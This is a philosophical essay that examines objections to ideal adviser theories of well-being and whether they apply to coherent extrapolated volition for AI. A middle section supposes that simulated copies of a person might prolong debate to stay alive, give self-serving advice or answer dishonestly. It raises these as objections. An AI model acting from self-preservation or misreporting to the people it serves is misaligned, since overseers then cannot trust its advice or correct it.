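Even a single idealised adviser could give bad advice, because whatever made it well informed may also have damaged its judgement. Sobel's other three objections from 1994 are that the adviser might be unable to judge many lives fairly after living them, that living them might drive it mad, and that an adviser used to a perfect existence might conclude that its ordinary self would be better off dead.

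### Why an adviser might have to live many lives

Sobel argues that nobody can judge certain lives without living them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains the idea with a choice between two films. Someone could know both plots but would still have to watch the films to learn how each would affect him. John Stuart Mill used a similar test in 1861 to compare pleasures. If nearly everyone who has experienced two pleasures prefers one of them, he wrote, that one is more desirable.

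Sobel adds that living one life can spoil a person's judgement of another life. Campbell (2006) illustrates this in *Phenomenal Well-Being* with the assassination of John F. Kennedy. If an adviser lives several lives that include 1963 and remembers each of them, the news will shock it only the first time, so it won't find out what the later lives are like for someone who doesn't know what is coming. Similarly, an adviser that remembered hospitals and supermarkets could not experience the hunter-gatherer Fred's life as Fred does.

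If both claims are true, the adviser must live every life without remembering the others. Sobel therefore considers an amnesia model. An idealised Fred lives one possible life, forgets it, and then lives the next. After the last life, all the memories return at once and he decides which life the actual Fred should have. Campbell compares this to a dreamer who takes each dream for reality and remembers them all on waking.

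Sobel thinks the amnesia model fails too, because of what happens when the memories return. Muehlhauser and Williamson saw that his argument could affect CEV. Anyone who accepts both claims about experience has a strong reason to use the amnesia model for personal CEV, and would then have to deal with its failures.

### Remembering many lives at once

Suppose one of the lives the adviser remembers is that of a hermit who has known only his cave. Living that life is very different from suddenly remembering it along with a thousand others. The adviser judges the life from an outlook the hermit never had, so its opinion may reveal little about how good the life was for him.

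This objection depends partly on the limits of human memory. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 men hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly warmer. When asked which trial they would repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. A whole life would be much harder to remember accurately. An adviser that took a week to recall a fifty-year life would have to compress about 2,600 weeks into one, and its verdict could depend on which moments it recalled.

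Campbell thinks a better memory would solve most of this problem. His adviser remembers exactly how each moment felt and can relive any two lives as often as it likes before comparing them. Another critic, Don Loeb, worried that repetition would make an adviser bored or bitter, but with amnesia every repetition would feel like the first.

Campbell concedes that nobody can at the same moment fully appreciate a sadist's delight in cruelty and a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering. He replies that nobody can fully appreciate the tastes of chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same moment either, and people still compare them. This reply works for the judgement Campbell wants, which is only about how satisfying each life felt. He suggests that even a laboratory rat might make such judgements by pressing levers.

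He also recognises that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that most people's idealised selves would hopefully not want it for them. An ideal adviser has to say which life it prefers for Fred, and its preference depends on what it values as well as on how the lives felt. A perfect memory therefore doesn't solve Rosati's problem of finding an outlook from which to choose.

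If the AI put a single simulated copy of Fred through the amnesia procedure, the whole objection would apply to that copy. The designers could give the copy a perfect memory, but this might alter its mind so much that it would no longer be a version of Fred.

Muehlhauser and Williamson think that their parliament avoids the objection because each delegate is a copy that lives only one life, so it doesn't have to forget a life or remember several. They acknowledge that no delegate will have enough experience to compare his own life with all the others. Suppose that a copy who became a doctor rates his life at 9 out of 10, and a copy who became a musician rates his at 7. The doctor may have had a better life, or the musician may have higher standards, and neither copy knows enough to tell which is true.

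A direct approximation has no memories to lose or recover. In his 2013 comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, Yudkowsky says that the amnesia problem disappears if a construed volition can look over all the lives that Fred might live, since it doesn't forget anything. But even with a perfect memory, the AI still has to put the doctor's life and the musician's life on a common scale.

### Whether the process would drive an adviser mad

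Sobel also worries that the amnesia procedure might drive the adviser insane. A philosopher could require the adviser to be sane as well as informed and rational. Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that perhaps anyone similar enough to Fred to set the standard for his good would go insane. If so, no suitable adviser would exist.

This objection depends on how much a human mind can bear. Nobody has tested a mind in this way, but a small risk from each life could add up. Suppose that each recovered life has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the copy's mind, and that these risks are independent. After 1,000 lives, the chance that the copy is still sane is

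0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If 1,000 copies each live one of these lives, none of them has to recover a lost life, so this source of madness disappears. Some lives may still drive the copies that live them mad, but the others can still give advice.

An approximation does not live through anything, so it cannot go mad, but it could still give mad advice if its designers chose the wrong target. Suppose they ask the AI to estimate what Fred would say after living a thousand lives and remembering them all. If Fred would be raving by then, an accurate estimate would reproduce his raving.

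The designers could instead ask what Fred would want if he knew more. This wording doesn't require the thousand lives, but it leaves open whether "knew more" includes knowing what each life is like. If someone can learn that only by living the life, the approximation has to estimate what Fred would think after an experience that nobody in the computation has had.

### Transformative experience

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul gives the best-known defence of the idea that experience can be necessary in this way. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, which they could not have learned without it. For example, in a thought experiment Frank Jackson published in 1982, a woman named Mary knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees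 something red, she seems to learn something new.

Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person cares about most. She thinks having a first child can transform someone in both ways. In another of her examples, a person has one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand what it is like.

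Suppose Fred gets this chance. He cannot imagine a vampire's life well enough to know how much he would like it. He cannot learn this from his friends' reports either, because they have the tastes of vampires and he doesn't. Paul concludes that Fred cannot choose rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like for him. He could choose on other grounds, such as whether he wants to discover a new kind of life.

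Paul's argument supports Sobel only where the value of a life depends on what it is like to live it. Fred, for example, can reject life as a slave trader without caring whether he would enjoy it. Anton Tupa went further in a 2006 doctoral thesis, arguing that an adviser could judge a life perfectly without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. He doubted that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. He seems wrong about severe pain, since someone who had never felt any could know all the facts about it and still not grasp how bad it is.

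People can also judge some experiences quite well without having had them. In his later article, Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be unhappy. Her friends might see that the couple are incompatible, though none of them has married him. People judge an unfamiliar dish by its resemblance to ones they know.

Other people's reports of an experience can be better evidence of how enjoyable it will be than a description of it. In 2009 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had women predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a particular man. Women who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him made better predictions than women who had seen his profile and photograph.

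For familiar experiences, a direct approximation could rely on people who have already had them. It would only need to estimate how Fred would judge fatherhood if he knew what it was like, which does not require knowing fatherhood as a father does. Similarly, a doctor with no colour vision can predict which colours a patient will confuse. The AI could learn from millions of parents, including many who resemble Fred, without creating simulated ones.

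But a very powerful AI might offer people lives that nobody has ever lived, such as life as a computer program that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so there would be no reports to learn from. If nobody can judge such a life without living it, the approximation would have to represent what that life is like without anything living it. Yudkowsky writes that understanding consciousness better has not helped him much to "model things getting wet without modeling any water".

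A simulated copy could live the new life and report on it, though the copy might have moral claims. If the AI used an approximation instead, it could not check the estimate unless someone lived that life, so it should treat its judgement of such lives as very uncertain, even if it predicts people's views on fatherhood well. This uncertainty would matter more for CEV than for most advice, because choosing what should replace the initial procedure may mean choosing among futures full of unfamiliar lives.

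### What an addict's enthusiasm shows

Even when someone has lived a life, their approval may not be a good reason to recommend it. Yudkowsky says that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think it was a great idea, but he does not want an AI to treat this predictable enthusiasm as a reason to give him any. He suggests that the AI should model how his current values judge possible future experiences. These values include how much he cares now about satisfying desires he would acquire later.

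A simple formula, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows the difference. Let v be how much the present Fred values a life apart from any new desires it would give him. Let s be how well that life would satisfy the new desires, and let w be how much he now cares about satisfying desires of that kind. The value of the life is then

v + w × s.

Suppose learning the violin has a v of 1 and an s of 8, while taking heroin has a v of −5 and an s of 20. If the AI counts all future desires at full strength, w is 1 for both. The violin scores 9 and heroin scores 15, so the AI recommends heroin. But suppose Fred would be glad to acquire a love of music, so its w is 0.5, and doesn't care at all about satisfying an addiction, so its w is 0. The violin then scores 5 and heroin scores −5.

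The heroin case shows that living a life doesn't by itself make someone a good judge of it. An addict knows how heroin feels, which Fred does not, but he also has a craving that affects his judgement. Someone who recovered years ago may remember the feeling without the same craving, and could be a better adviser than either of them. Knowledge and motivation are harder to separate in parenthood, because much of what a parent learns is what it is like to love the child.

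Relying on present values can also protect a person's faults. Norlin describes Rosati's example of someone who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their failings. An adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand how they feel, and may then want her to be gentler. If she lacks empathy, though, she may not care. Rosati compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself who is obsessed with chocolate wants her to.

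This comparison fits the heroin case well, but many people would hesitate to treat kindness like a taste for chocolate. CEV partly answers this concern by considering what people wish they were like. If a callous Fred wishes he were kinder, the AI can give the pleasures of friendship a higher w than he gives them now. If he is happy to be callous, his present values give the AI no reason to do so. Yudkowsky accepts that the AI still faces the difficult problem of reflecting Fred's care for his future selves without adopting whatever desires those selves would have.

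A simulated copy of Fred who had lived as an addict would probably recommend heroin. If the AI used several copies, the addict would have only one vote, but other copies might have joined cults or acquired different cravings. The AI could discount their advice and judge each life by the present Fred's values, using the copies only to learn what each life is like.

A direct approximation could compare the violin with heroin without addicting anyone. The comparison would depend on the values it inferred for v and w, and Fred's behaviour alone might not reveal them.

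### Whether an adviser would think its ordinary self better off dead

An adviser used to perfection might look at Fred's life as most people would look at their own life after severe brain damage. Sobel fears it might decide that Fred would be better off dead. Death can sometimes be good for a person, so this verdict is not always mistaken. But the adviser might reach it by comparing Fred's life with its own, even if Fred's life was well worth living.

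People's judgements of other lives seem to depend on their own position. In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance published ratings of life with various illnesses, on a scale where 0 meant death and 1 meant full health. Members of the public rated life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56, so both groups rated it as better than death. The public may have exaggerated the loss, or the patients may have lowered their standards.

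Yudkowsky suggests that the objection may come from people's tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes this tendency and treats outcomes as changes from a person's current position.

This tendency alone would not make death look better than Fred's life. Suppose death is worth 0, Fred's life 50 and the adviser's life 100. From the adviser's position, Fred's life is a loss of 50 and death a loss of 100. Doubling both losses gives −100 and −200, so death still looks worse. To reach Sobel's conclusion, the adviser must also judge the two by different standards. For instance, it might rate death at 0 because the dead feel nothing, but rate Fred's life at −100 because it would feel like a constant loss. It might also have become so used to perfection that it no longer thinks Fred's life is worth living.

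Prospect theory could still lead to bad advice when Fred faces a risk. Suppose that an operation would give him a 50% chance of the adviser's perfect life and a 50% chance of death. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory, a gain of x counts as x^0.88 and a loss of x counts as −2.25 × x^0.88. The theory also adjusts probabilities, but that doesn't change the result here. From Fred's position, the operation is worth

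0.5 × 50^0.88 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 50^0.88 ≈ −20,

so he refuses it. From the adviser's position, leaving Fred as he is counts as

−2.25 × 50^0.88 ≈ −70,

while the operation counts as

−0.5 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ −65.

The adviser therefore recommends the operation, and would risk Fred's life to avoid a loss that Fred does not feel.

Yudkowsky replies that a construal has to turn these relative judgements into consistent values for outcomes anyway, so a construed volition would not see Fred's life as a terrible loss compared with its own position. It would also model the original Fred accurately and know that he would experience improvements to his life as large, joyful gains. Fred's feelings of gain and loss would therefore still count as part of his experience.

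This removes the adviser's bias, but the AI still has to work out what the outcomes are worth to Fred. In an experiment published in 1990, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some people a mug and asked how much money they would accept for it. They asked others to choose between receiving the mug and receiving various sums. Everyone would leave with either the mug or some money, but the typical owner wanted about $7 for the mug and the typical chooser valued it at about $3. To put a single value on having the mug, an AI has to decide which judgement to trust.

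The decision matters more when someone is strongly attached to what he already has. Suppose Fred refuses to exchange his grandfather's house for a slightly better one. The AI could treat his refusal as an exaggerated fear of loss and advise him to move. Or it could count living in his grandfather's house as a separate outcome that Fred values, and advise him to stay. The second approach would preserve his attachment, but an AI could explain away any inconsistency by describing the outcomes in enough detail. It would need to know which attachments Fred himself would want to keep.

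Some comparisons with a better past also reflect sincere values. A woman might say that she would rather die than live with severe dementia, even if she would be content. If the AI valued outcomes only by how they felt at the time, it would ignore her wish, but if it gave that wish full weight, it might recommend death for someone who was enjoying her life.

A commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article proposed a more cheerful solution. If the adviser found its own life so much better than Fred's, it should recommend raising Fred to its level. The commenter thought this must be possible because the AI had already done it to create the adviser. But changing a computer model is different from changing a living brain, and a direct approximation might never have created such an adviser. Fred also might not want the change.

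A single copy that had lived a perfect life would be vulnerable to Sobel's objection if it got used to that life as a human would. Using several copies would help if some had lived modestly, because they would be less likely to find Fred's life unbearable. If all the copies had much better lives than Fred, they could share the same bias. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that the objection may still apply to their parliament.

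A direct approximation never gets used to a better life, but it could learn the bias from its data. The AI would rate life on dialysis at 0.39 if it learned from healthy people and at 0.56 if it learned from patients. It would have to decide how far each group's position had affected that group's judgement.

### Advice in the adviser's own interest

A sane adviser with an accurate view of Fred's life might still care more about itself than about Fred. Another commenter on the same article imagined that the simulated copies in a parliament might prolong the debate to stay alive, or recommend whatever would make Fred become most like them. They might even decide that he wasn't really them, and choose the life that would be most amusing to watch.

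Shemmer explains why full information and good reasoning would not prevent this. If Fred's informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for Fred, we should conclude that he had a perverse wish to see Fred suffer, not that hard work was good for Fred. A philosopher could require the adviser to be benevolent, but being benevolent towards Fred means trying to promote his well-being. The definition would then be circular, because the theory is supposed to define well-being.

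An adviser with good intentions might also want things for Fred that are not good for him. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* discusses a similar problem for theories that compare people's well-being by asking which life an imaginary spectator would prefer. The spectator might prefer one life for moral reasons unrelated to well-being. Likewise, a saintly adviser might want Fred to sacrifice himself for strangers.

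Railton's wording makes selfish advice less of a problem, because the adviser must imagine being back in the actual person's place. An adviser who expected to wake up tomorrow as Fred would have a selfish reason to advise him well, since he would have to do the hard work himself. But imagining this could also strengthen the better-off-dead objection, because the adviser would be imagining his own loss of perfection.

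Shemmer also proposes that the adviser may recommend something only if someone Fred has good reason to trust could, at least in principle, see why the advice is justified. Suppose Fred's informed self converts to a religion, and the evidence permits but doesn't require this. He might want Fred to convert too, but it could still be unreasonable for Fred to follow him. Shemmer's condition would exclude such advice even if the informed self meant well.

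Circularity matters less to designers, who do not have to define well-being. They could ignore a copy that recommended pointless suffering without having a complete theory of what is good for Fred. A subtler bias, such as a copy wanting Fred to follow the same career it did, would be much harder to detect.

A simulated copy could still answer Railton's question dishonestly, since it may know that it will never live Fred's life and that the AI will switch it off after the interview. The AI could trick it into believing it was about to become Fred, but the copy might discover the deception. Several copies might expose one another's bias towards particular careers, though they would all have the same reason to prolong the debate unless it had a fixed time limit.

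A direct approximation would have no life of its own to protect, and it could use Fred's actual circumstances to calculate what he should do. It could still reproduce selfish advice if its designers built it to predict what an informed copy of Fred would say. The designers would have to make it estimate what Fred would want for himself in his own place, and check that it had not learned the copy's interests instead.

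## Whether arguments about human advisers apply to an estimate

A direct approximation can't get bored, go mad or prolong a debate to stay alive. One commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article thought that this might make many objections to ideal advisers irrelevant to CEV. The comment was only a paragraph long, but it contains an argument with several steps:

1. Objections such as Sobel's rely on what we know about human minds, because philosophers usually imagine an ideal adviser as someone much like an actual human.
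2. CEV, by contrast, is an efficient way to approximate what people would want.
3. An efficient approximation probably wouldn't model many copies of a person and then enhance their minds, so it need not contain a human-like adviser.
4. We therefore can't assume that what we know about human minds applies to the system that produces the verdict.
5. So Sobel's objections lose their force when someone uses them against CEV.

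The commenter wrote only that this "seems to undermine" Sobel's arguments. A shorter, blunter comment accused Sobel of anthropomorphising the adviser, for example when he worries that some experiences might drive it mad.

This is unfair to Sobel, because his adviser is by definition a version of a human being. If living a thousand lives would drive Fred mad, it would probably drive an idealised Fred mad too, unless the idealisation changed how his mind copes with experience. But it would be a mistake to assume that a computation that isn't a version of anyone would also go mad.

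The claim that an approximation need not contain a human-like adviser is plausible in easy cases. An AI can use a few multiplications to work out that Fred doesn't want bleach. But nobody knows whether any procedure much simpler than a copy of him could predict what he would think after fifty years of study.

Even if such a procedure exists, it could learn an adviser's faults from its data. An AI that relied on healthy people's ratings of life on dialysis, for example, would share whatever bias those people have.

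### What the estimate is about

An estimate is accurate if it matches its target, however the AI arrived at it. If the target is what an idealised human would say, an accurate estimate will reproduce any flaws in that human's judgement.

Suppose an AI has to estimate what 100 people's ideal advisers would recommend. In 30 cases, the adviser has become so used to a perfect life that it would wrongly conclude that the actual person is better off dead. An AI that predicts the advisers perfectly will repeat this mistake in all 30 cases. Another AI, which ignores this effect, will never make the mistake. But if the designers defined success as matching the advisers, they would have to count the second AI as wrong in 30 cases and prefer the first.

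The commenter's argument therefore also depends on the assumption that the target of the estimate doesn't contain a human-like adviser either. This is doubtful, because Yudkowsky's own examples of what the AI should approximate, such as your views after fifty years of growing up, describe a human being who changes.

The rest of CEV's definition gives some protection because it refers to people as they wish they were. Hardly anyone wishes to be mad, so a version of Fred who had lost his mind would fit the definition poorly. The definition less clearly excludes a version who has grown used to luxury, since Fred might be glad to become that person.

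Designers can test any objection by imagining that the AI's estimate is perfect. If the objection still applies, the problem is what they asked the AI to find, and computing it differently won't help.

### Taking the adviser out of the target

A defender of the commenter could accept all this and change what is being estimated. In Yudkowsky's 2013 formula, for example, the target is the action that would best serve Fred's present values, given the true facts. Nobody in that description lives a thousand lives or gets used to perfection, so nobody's judgement could be impaired.

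Another commenter proposed a different target for a similar reason. The commenter argued that the "insane parliament" and the verdict that Fred is better off dead both arise because the experiences an adviser evaluates also change its standards for evaluating them. The commenter suggested fixing the standards in advance. For example, Fred could choose a weighted average of how long he lives, how happy he is, whether he has children and how much he influences the world. The AI would score every simulated life by this formula, and Fred would pick one he liked from the ten highest-scoring lives.

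Such a target needs a new explanation of why Fred should care about the verdict. An ideal adviser theorist can tell him that the advice is what he would want for his actual self if he understood his situation. A score has no such connection to him unless the formula already captures what he values.

Suppose one life scores 9 for length and 5 for happiness, while another scores 7 and 8. With equal weights, the second life scores higher overall, 7.5 to 7. With weights of 0.7 for length and 0.3 for happiness, the first scores higher, 7.8 to 7.3. Fred can reasonably ask which weights are correct, but he can't ask an idealised version of himself, because the designers have removed it. According to one reply to the proposal, anyone who already had a well-defined formula for Fred's values wouldn't need the rest of the procedure.

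The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point with an imaginary robot called Clippy. A particular part of Clippy's code contains its programmers' instruction to maximise paperclips, and anyone who wants to know what Clippy values can look there. In humans, beliefs, values and habits of thought are mixed together, with no separate place for values. Philosophers idealise a person in the hope of getting from this mixture something that specifies what the person values, as the instruction does for Clippy.

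Yudkowsky's formula is easier to defend than the weighted average because it corrects Fred's mistakes by his own standards. He wanted water, but the glass contains bleach. However, only some of the changes that people hope idealisation will make are corrections of this kind.

Carlsmith lists eight such changes, and only one simply corrects a mistake about how to get what one wants. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, unaware that it is a robot with no feelings. The other cases are harder. Betty campaigns for a cause, but would reject her passion for it if she knew it came from a wish to impress a friend. Denny plans to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Giovanni has three moral opinions that can't all be true, and would give up a particular one if he had to choose.

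Denny already knows that the charity would save lives, so correcting his beliefs changes nothing. To include his case, the designers would have to define the target as what Denny would want after imagining those lives vividly. The target would then depend on a human imagination again, and Denny might be moved too much by some things and too little by others. Carlsmith suspects that idealisation appeals to people partly because they confuse cases like Denny's with cases like Alfred's.

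### Defining a person's good and estimating it

In another defense of CEV, Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that some of Sobel's objections apply to personal CEV, but argue that an objection that defeats a definition may not defeat a method of estimation.

According to an ideal adviser theory, something is good for Fred *because* his idealised self would want it for him. Carlsmith stresses that "because" is essential. Without it, the idealised Fred might only be good at noticing what is good for the actual Fred, while something else makes it good. Personal CEV, by contrast, is only a way to find out what is good for Fred.

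A single counterexample can refute a definition without making an estimate useless. Measles, for example, is an infection with a particular virus, and doctors often recognise it by the rash. A patient with the rash but not the virus would refute a definition of measles as the rash, but would only show that the rash is an imperfect sign of the disease. Likewise, one adviser who recommends something terrible is enough to refute a definition of a person's good, but a method of estimation that fails once in a thousand cases might still be useful. How useful depends on the number of cases, since an AI that used the method to decide the lives of 8 billion people would fail 8 million of them.

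Economists have a similar choice about preferences. Fumagalli, in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, discusses an "evidential" account, on which people's preferences can reliably indicate what is good for them if they judge it well, but don't have to be what makes it good.

Muehlhauser and Williamson required unambiguous answers from a definition but not from an estimate, and a commenter thought this should be reversed. A good theory of what counts as a heap of sand should be vague, because heaps are vague, and we would be suspicious of a theory that drew the line at exactly 4,712 grains. But someone whose job is to clear away heaps has to decide what to do about every pile. Similarly, an AI has to decide what to do about Fred's choice of career, even if it decides to leave him alone.

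The AI can report that extrapolating Fred's wishes gives no single answer, so it doesn't need an unambiguous account of what he wants. It still needs a definite rule for what to do when his wishes are ambiguous.

Estimating can also be harder than defining. A philosopher may define a person's good by what an idealised self would want without being able to find out what that is, but for the designers of an AI this difficulty is a serious obstacle. Sobel mentions a common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised person would want, and he uses it to defend idealisation. He argues that if philosophers had invented idealised selves to get answers they already believed, they would hardly have chosen selves whose answers are so hard to discover.

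If the idealised self is only evidence of what is good for Fred, the AI can go wrong in two places. Suppose, with invented figures, that Fred faces many choices between two options. His idealised self would pick the better one 80% of the time, and the AI correctly predicts that self's choice 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the AI picks the better option when both it and the idealised self are right or when both are wrong, which happens

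0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the time. Perfect prediction would raise this only to 80%. To do better, the AI would need other evidence about Fred's good, and the designers would need some account of his good to tell them what counts as evidence. Muehlhauser and Williamson don't supply one.

### Three kinds of objection

If we imagine a perfect estimate, the objections to ideal advisers fall into three groups. Some critics deny that there is any definite fact about what the idealised person would want. Others accept that such a fact exists but deny that it should guide the actual person. The remaining objections are about whether a human-like adviser would judge reliably.

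| What the critic denies | Examples | If the AI runs simulated copies | If the AI uses a direct approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is determinate | A person's idealised versions disagree; no single outlook allows someone to compare all lives | Applies | Applies |
| The target has authority | Idealised wishes have no better claim than actual ones; the idealised self is too different from the person | Applies | Applies |
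| A human-like adviser judges reliably | The adviser goes mad, gets used to perfection or gives selfish advice | Applies to any copy with the fault | Applies if the target includes such an adviser, or if the AI learned the fault from its data |

The commenter's argument works best against objections about reliability, and even then only if the designers keep the faulty adviser out of the target. It doesn't address the criticisms that the target is indeterminate or has no authority, because those don't depend on how the AI reaches its answer.

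Some objections belong in more than one row. If an adviser has got used to luxury and therefore thinks Fred would be better off dead, its judgement is unreliable. But suppose the adviser has no such bias, understands Fred's life perfectly, and sincerely holds a standard by which few human lives are worth living. Fred might agree that he would think this if he were idealised, and still see no reason to accept it.

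### Why idealised wishes should count for more

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argued that people who think desires determine what is good have no good reason to prefer idealised desires to actual ones. Sobel explains the argument with Enoch's example of a watch. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery to make it more reliable, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct and you would have no reason to repair it.

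Similarly, improving Fred's information makes sense if something other than his desires determines what is good for him, because a better-informed Fred is more likely to discover it. But if his desires determine what is good for him, Enoch sees no comparable reason to improve them first.

This objection applies to CEV's target, but not to the procedure for estimating it. The designers have an obvious reason to make the AI's estimate more accurate, because what Fred would want if he knew more doesn't depend on the estimate, just as the time doesn't depend on what a watch shows. They still have to explain why the AI should estimate what Fred would want if he knew more, rather than what he wants.

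They could reply that idealised wishes give better answers in cases like the bleach. Enoch accepts this for the sake of argument, but thinks a philosophical theory needs more, because many different theories could produce the same correct answers. An engineer needs less, since a design that reliably led to good outcomes would be worth building even if nobody could explain its philosophical basis. But nobody can check CEV's answers to the hardest questions, so the designers would have to rely on some explanation of why those answers deserve trust.

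Enoch also considers whether our ordinary habits justify idealisation. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they often try to imagine it more fully. He replies that they do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there are facts about value to discover. But he concedes that his argument doesn't refute a philosopher who openly proposes to revise what people mean by value. CEV's designers can use this concession, because they are choosing a goal for an AI and don't have to claim that "good" already means what extrapolated people would want.

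Sobel argued, in reply to Enoch, that a preference deserves authority if the person understands the options. Enoch was unconvinced and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. If Sobel is right, his explanation justifies the target, since Fred would understand his options better if he knew more. It doesn't directly justify an approximation that has no experience of what any option is like. Fred would have reason to follow the approximation only as far as it accurately predicted what he would want if he understood his options better.

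It makes sense to listen to someone who knows better than we do what is in a glass, but Carlsmith doubts that better understanding is still a convincing reason to listen when idealisation goes very far. He imagines that full information would require a brain the size of a galaxy, and calls the resulting version of himself "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. He can't explain to the actual Joe why this is good, except by comparing it to happiness and abstract jazz. The actual Joe would rather have a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing it would be a terrible mistake.

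Joe knows that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but also that the right drugs or brain surgery could make him agree to almost anything. He needs a reason to think the process improves his understanding, and he can't test this against an independent truth about value, because on this kind of theory there isn't one. Carlsmith asks what an ant would value if it had full information. One could perhaps enlarge an ant into a godlike mind, but it would be strange to say that this mind knew what the ant truly valued.

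An AI could estimate galaxy Joe's verdict without building him, and the actual Joe would still face the same choice between the machines and the puppies. His position might be worse, because he could not question galaxy Joe.

Carlsmith concludes that, in practice, a person may treat idealised selves as possible advisers and has to decide how far to trust each one. He describes a friend who was upset by the thought that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every process of idealisation led to it. A commenter on his essay added that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring to reflection than people who are undecided.

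The freedom to refuse is easier to preserve when someone only gives advice. Fred can ignore an ideal adviser, but if a very powerful AI acts on its estimate of what he would want, he may have no chance to refuse. CEV's designers would therefore have to build that freedom into the procedure, or justify acting without it.

### Whether the case for ideal advisers still holds

If what we know about human beings doesn't apply to a direct approximation, our reasons for trusting human advisers may not apply to it either. A wiser Fred would remember being Fred and would probably care what happened to him, but an approximation need not do either. Anyone who uses the commenter's argument to dismiss the objections should also give up any support drawn from imagining a wise and sympathetic version of oneself.

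Loeb (1995) helps show how much support would be left. He thinks full-information theories have survived many clever counterexamples because they appeal to two powerful intuitions. The first is roughly that a person's good must be connected to what can motivate that person. The second is that someone who is better informed is in a better position to judge. Loeb argues that no single theory can do justice to both.

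The motivational intuition doesn't require anyone to simulate the person being advised. A doctor might tell Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, that he would want clear liquids if he knew what was wrong with him. Lonnie would probably drink them, because he already wants to feel better. It makes no difference to him whether the doctor simulated a fully informed Lonnie or recognised the symptoms.

The connection weakens as the idealised person becomes less like the actual one. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. That self's wish to work on another theorem has little to do with a good life for the labourer. Railton's theory avoids this result because the informed self must consider what to want in the labourer's place. But Shemmer reports Rosati's view that a person might still say the fully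 informed self was "not really her" and feel no pull towards its advice.

Murphy compares this to a debate about Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and critics asked why the choices of these imaginary people should bind real ones. Rosati's own answer is that an ideal adviser's wishes can have authority if they address the concerns that made the person look for a better-informed view.

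A direct approximation gives people another reason to reject the advice. Someone who hears what their simulated copy wants can say that the copy isn't really them. Someone who hears an estimate can also say that the prediction is wrong. Telling them that the estimate is 95% reliable might answer the doubt about accuracy, but they could still say that the person whose wishes it predicts isn't really them.

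The intuition about knowledge applies to an estimate only if the AI uses what it knows about the choice to reach its verdict. It does so in the bleach case, where it replaces Fred's false belief with a true one and calculates again. But suppose an AI predicts Fred's extrapolated wishes from his age and income, because people like him usually end up with similar views. The AI may know a great deal about Fred's choice, but it hasn't used that knowledge to make the prediction. The prediction could still be accurate, but Fred would have to rely on the statistics rather than on the AI's knowledge of his choice.

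Approximation has a practical advantage if each estimate takes little computation, because the AI can then estimate what Fred would want after learning one fact, after a year's study and after fifty years of growing up. If all three versions want the same thing, nobody has to choose between being close to Fred and being well informed. If only the most distant version wants something, those two aims conflict, and more accurate estimates won't determine which should take priority.

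### Advisers that share a person's reasons

One experiment gives limited evidence about which kind of advice people accept. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

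Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. Suppose a participant's questionnaire showed that she cared more about kindness than achievement. The first adviser told her to go to the party because it would show that she cared about her friend. The second also told her to go, but because it would improve her reputation. The third told her to stay home, arguing that caring for a friend includes not exhausting yourself. So the first adviser shared both her decision and her reasons, the second only her decision, and the third only her reasons.

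When participants had to choose which adviser they would ask about a similar problem, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may value an alternative they hadn't favoured if it appeals to something they care about.

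Another possible explanation is that some participants chose the adviser that shared "only their reasons" because it also recommended what they actually wanted to do. The researchers used the questionnaire to infer what participants would do in each dilemma, instead of asking them. But someone who values kindness may still want to stay at home before an important presentation, and the researchers acknowledge that the same value can lead people to different actions.

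Participants no longer had a clear favourite when they considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. They also became less willing to use any of the advisers as the AI's role grew. They refused all three in 12% of cases when they only had to consult one, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain the difference between those two figures. The drafting questions involved different situations, so the 27% figure is harder to compare.

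Participants with stronger preferences between the competing values were more likely to refuse help with drafting. The third with the strongest preferences refused in 41% of cases, and the third with the weakest refused in 16%. This fits the suggestion that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring. However, the researchers described the analysis as exploratory and found no significant relationship when the AI would act alone.

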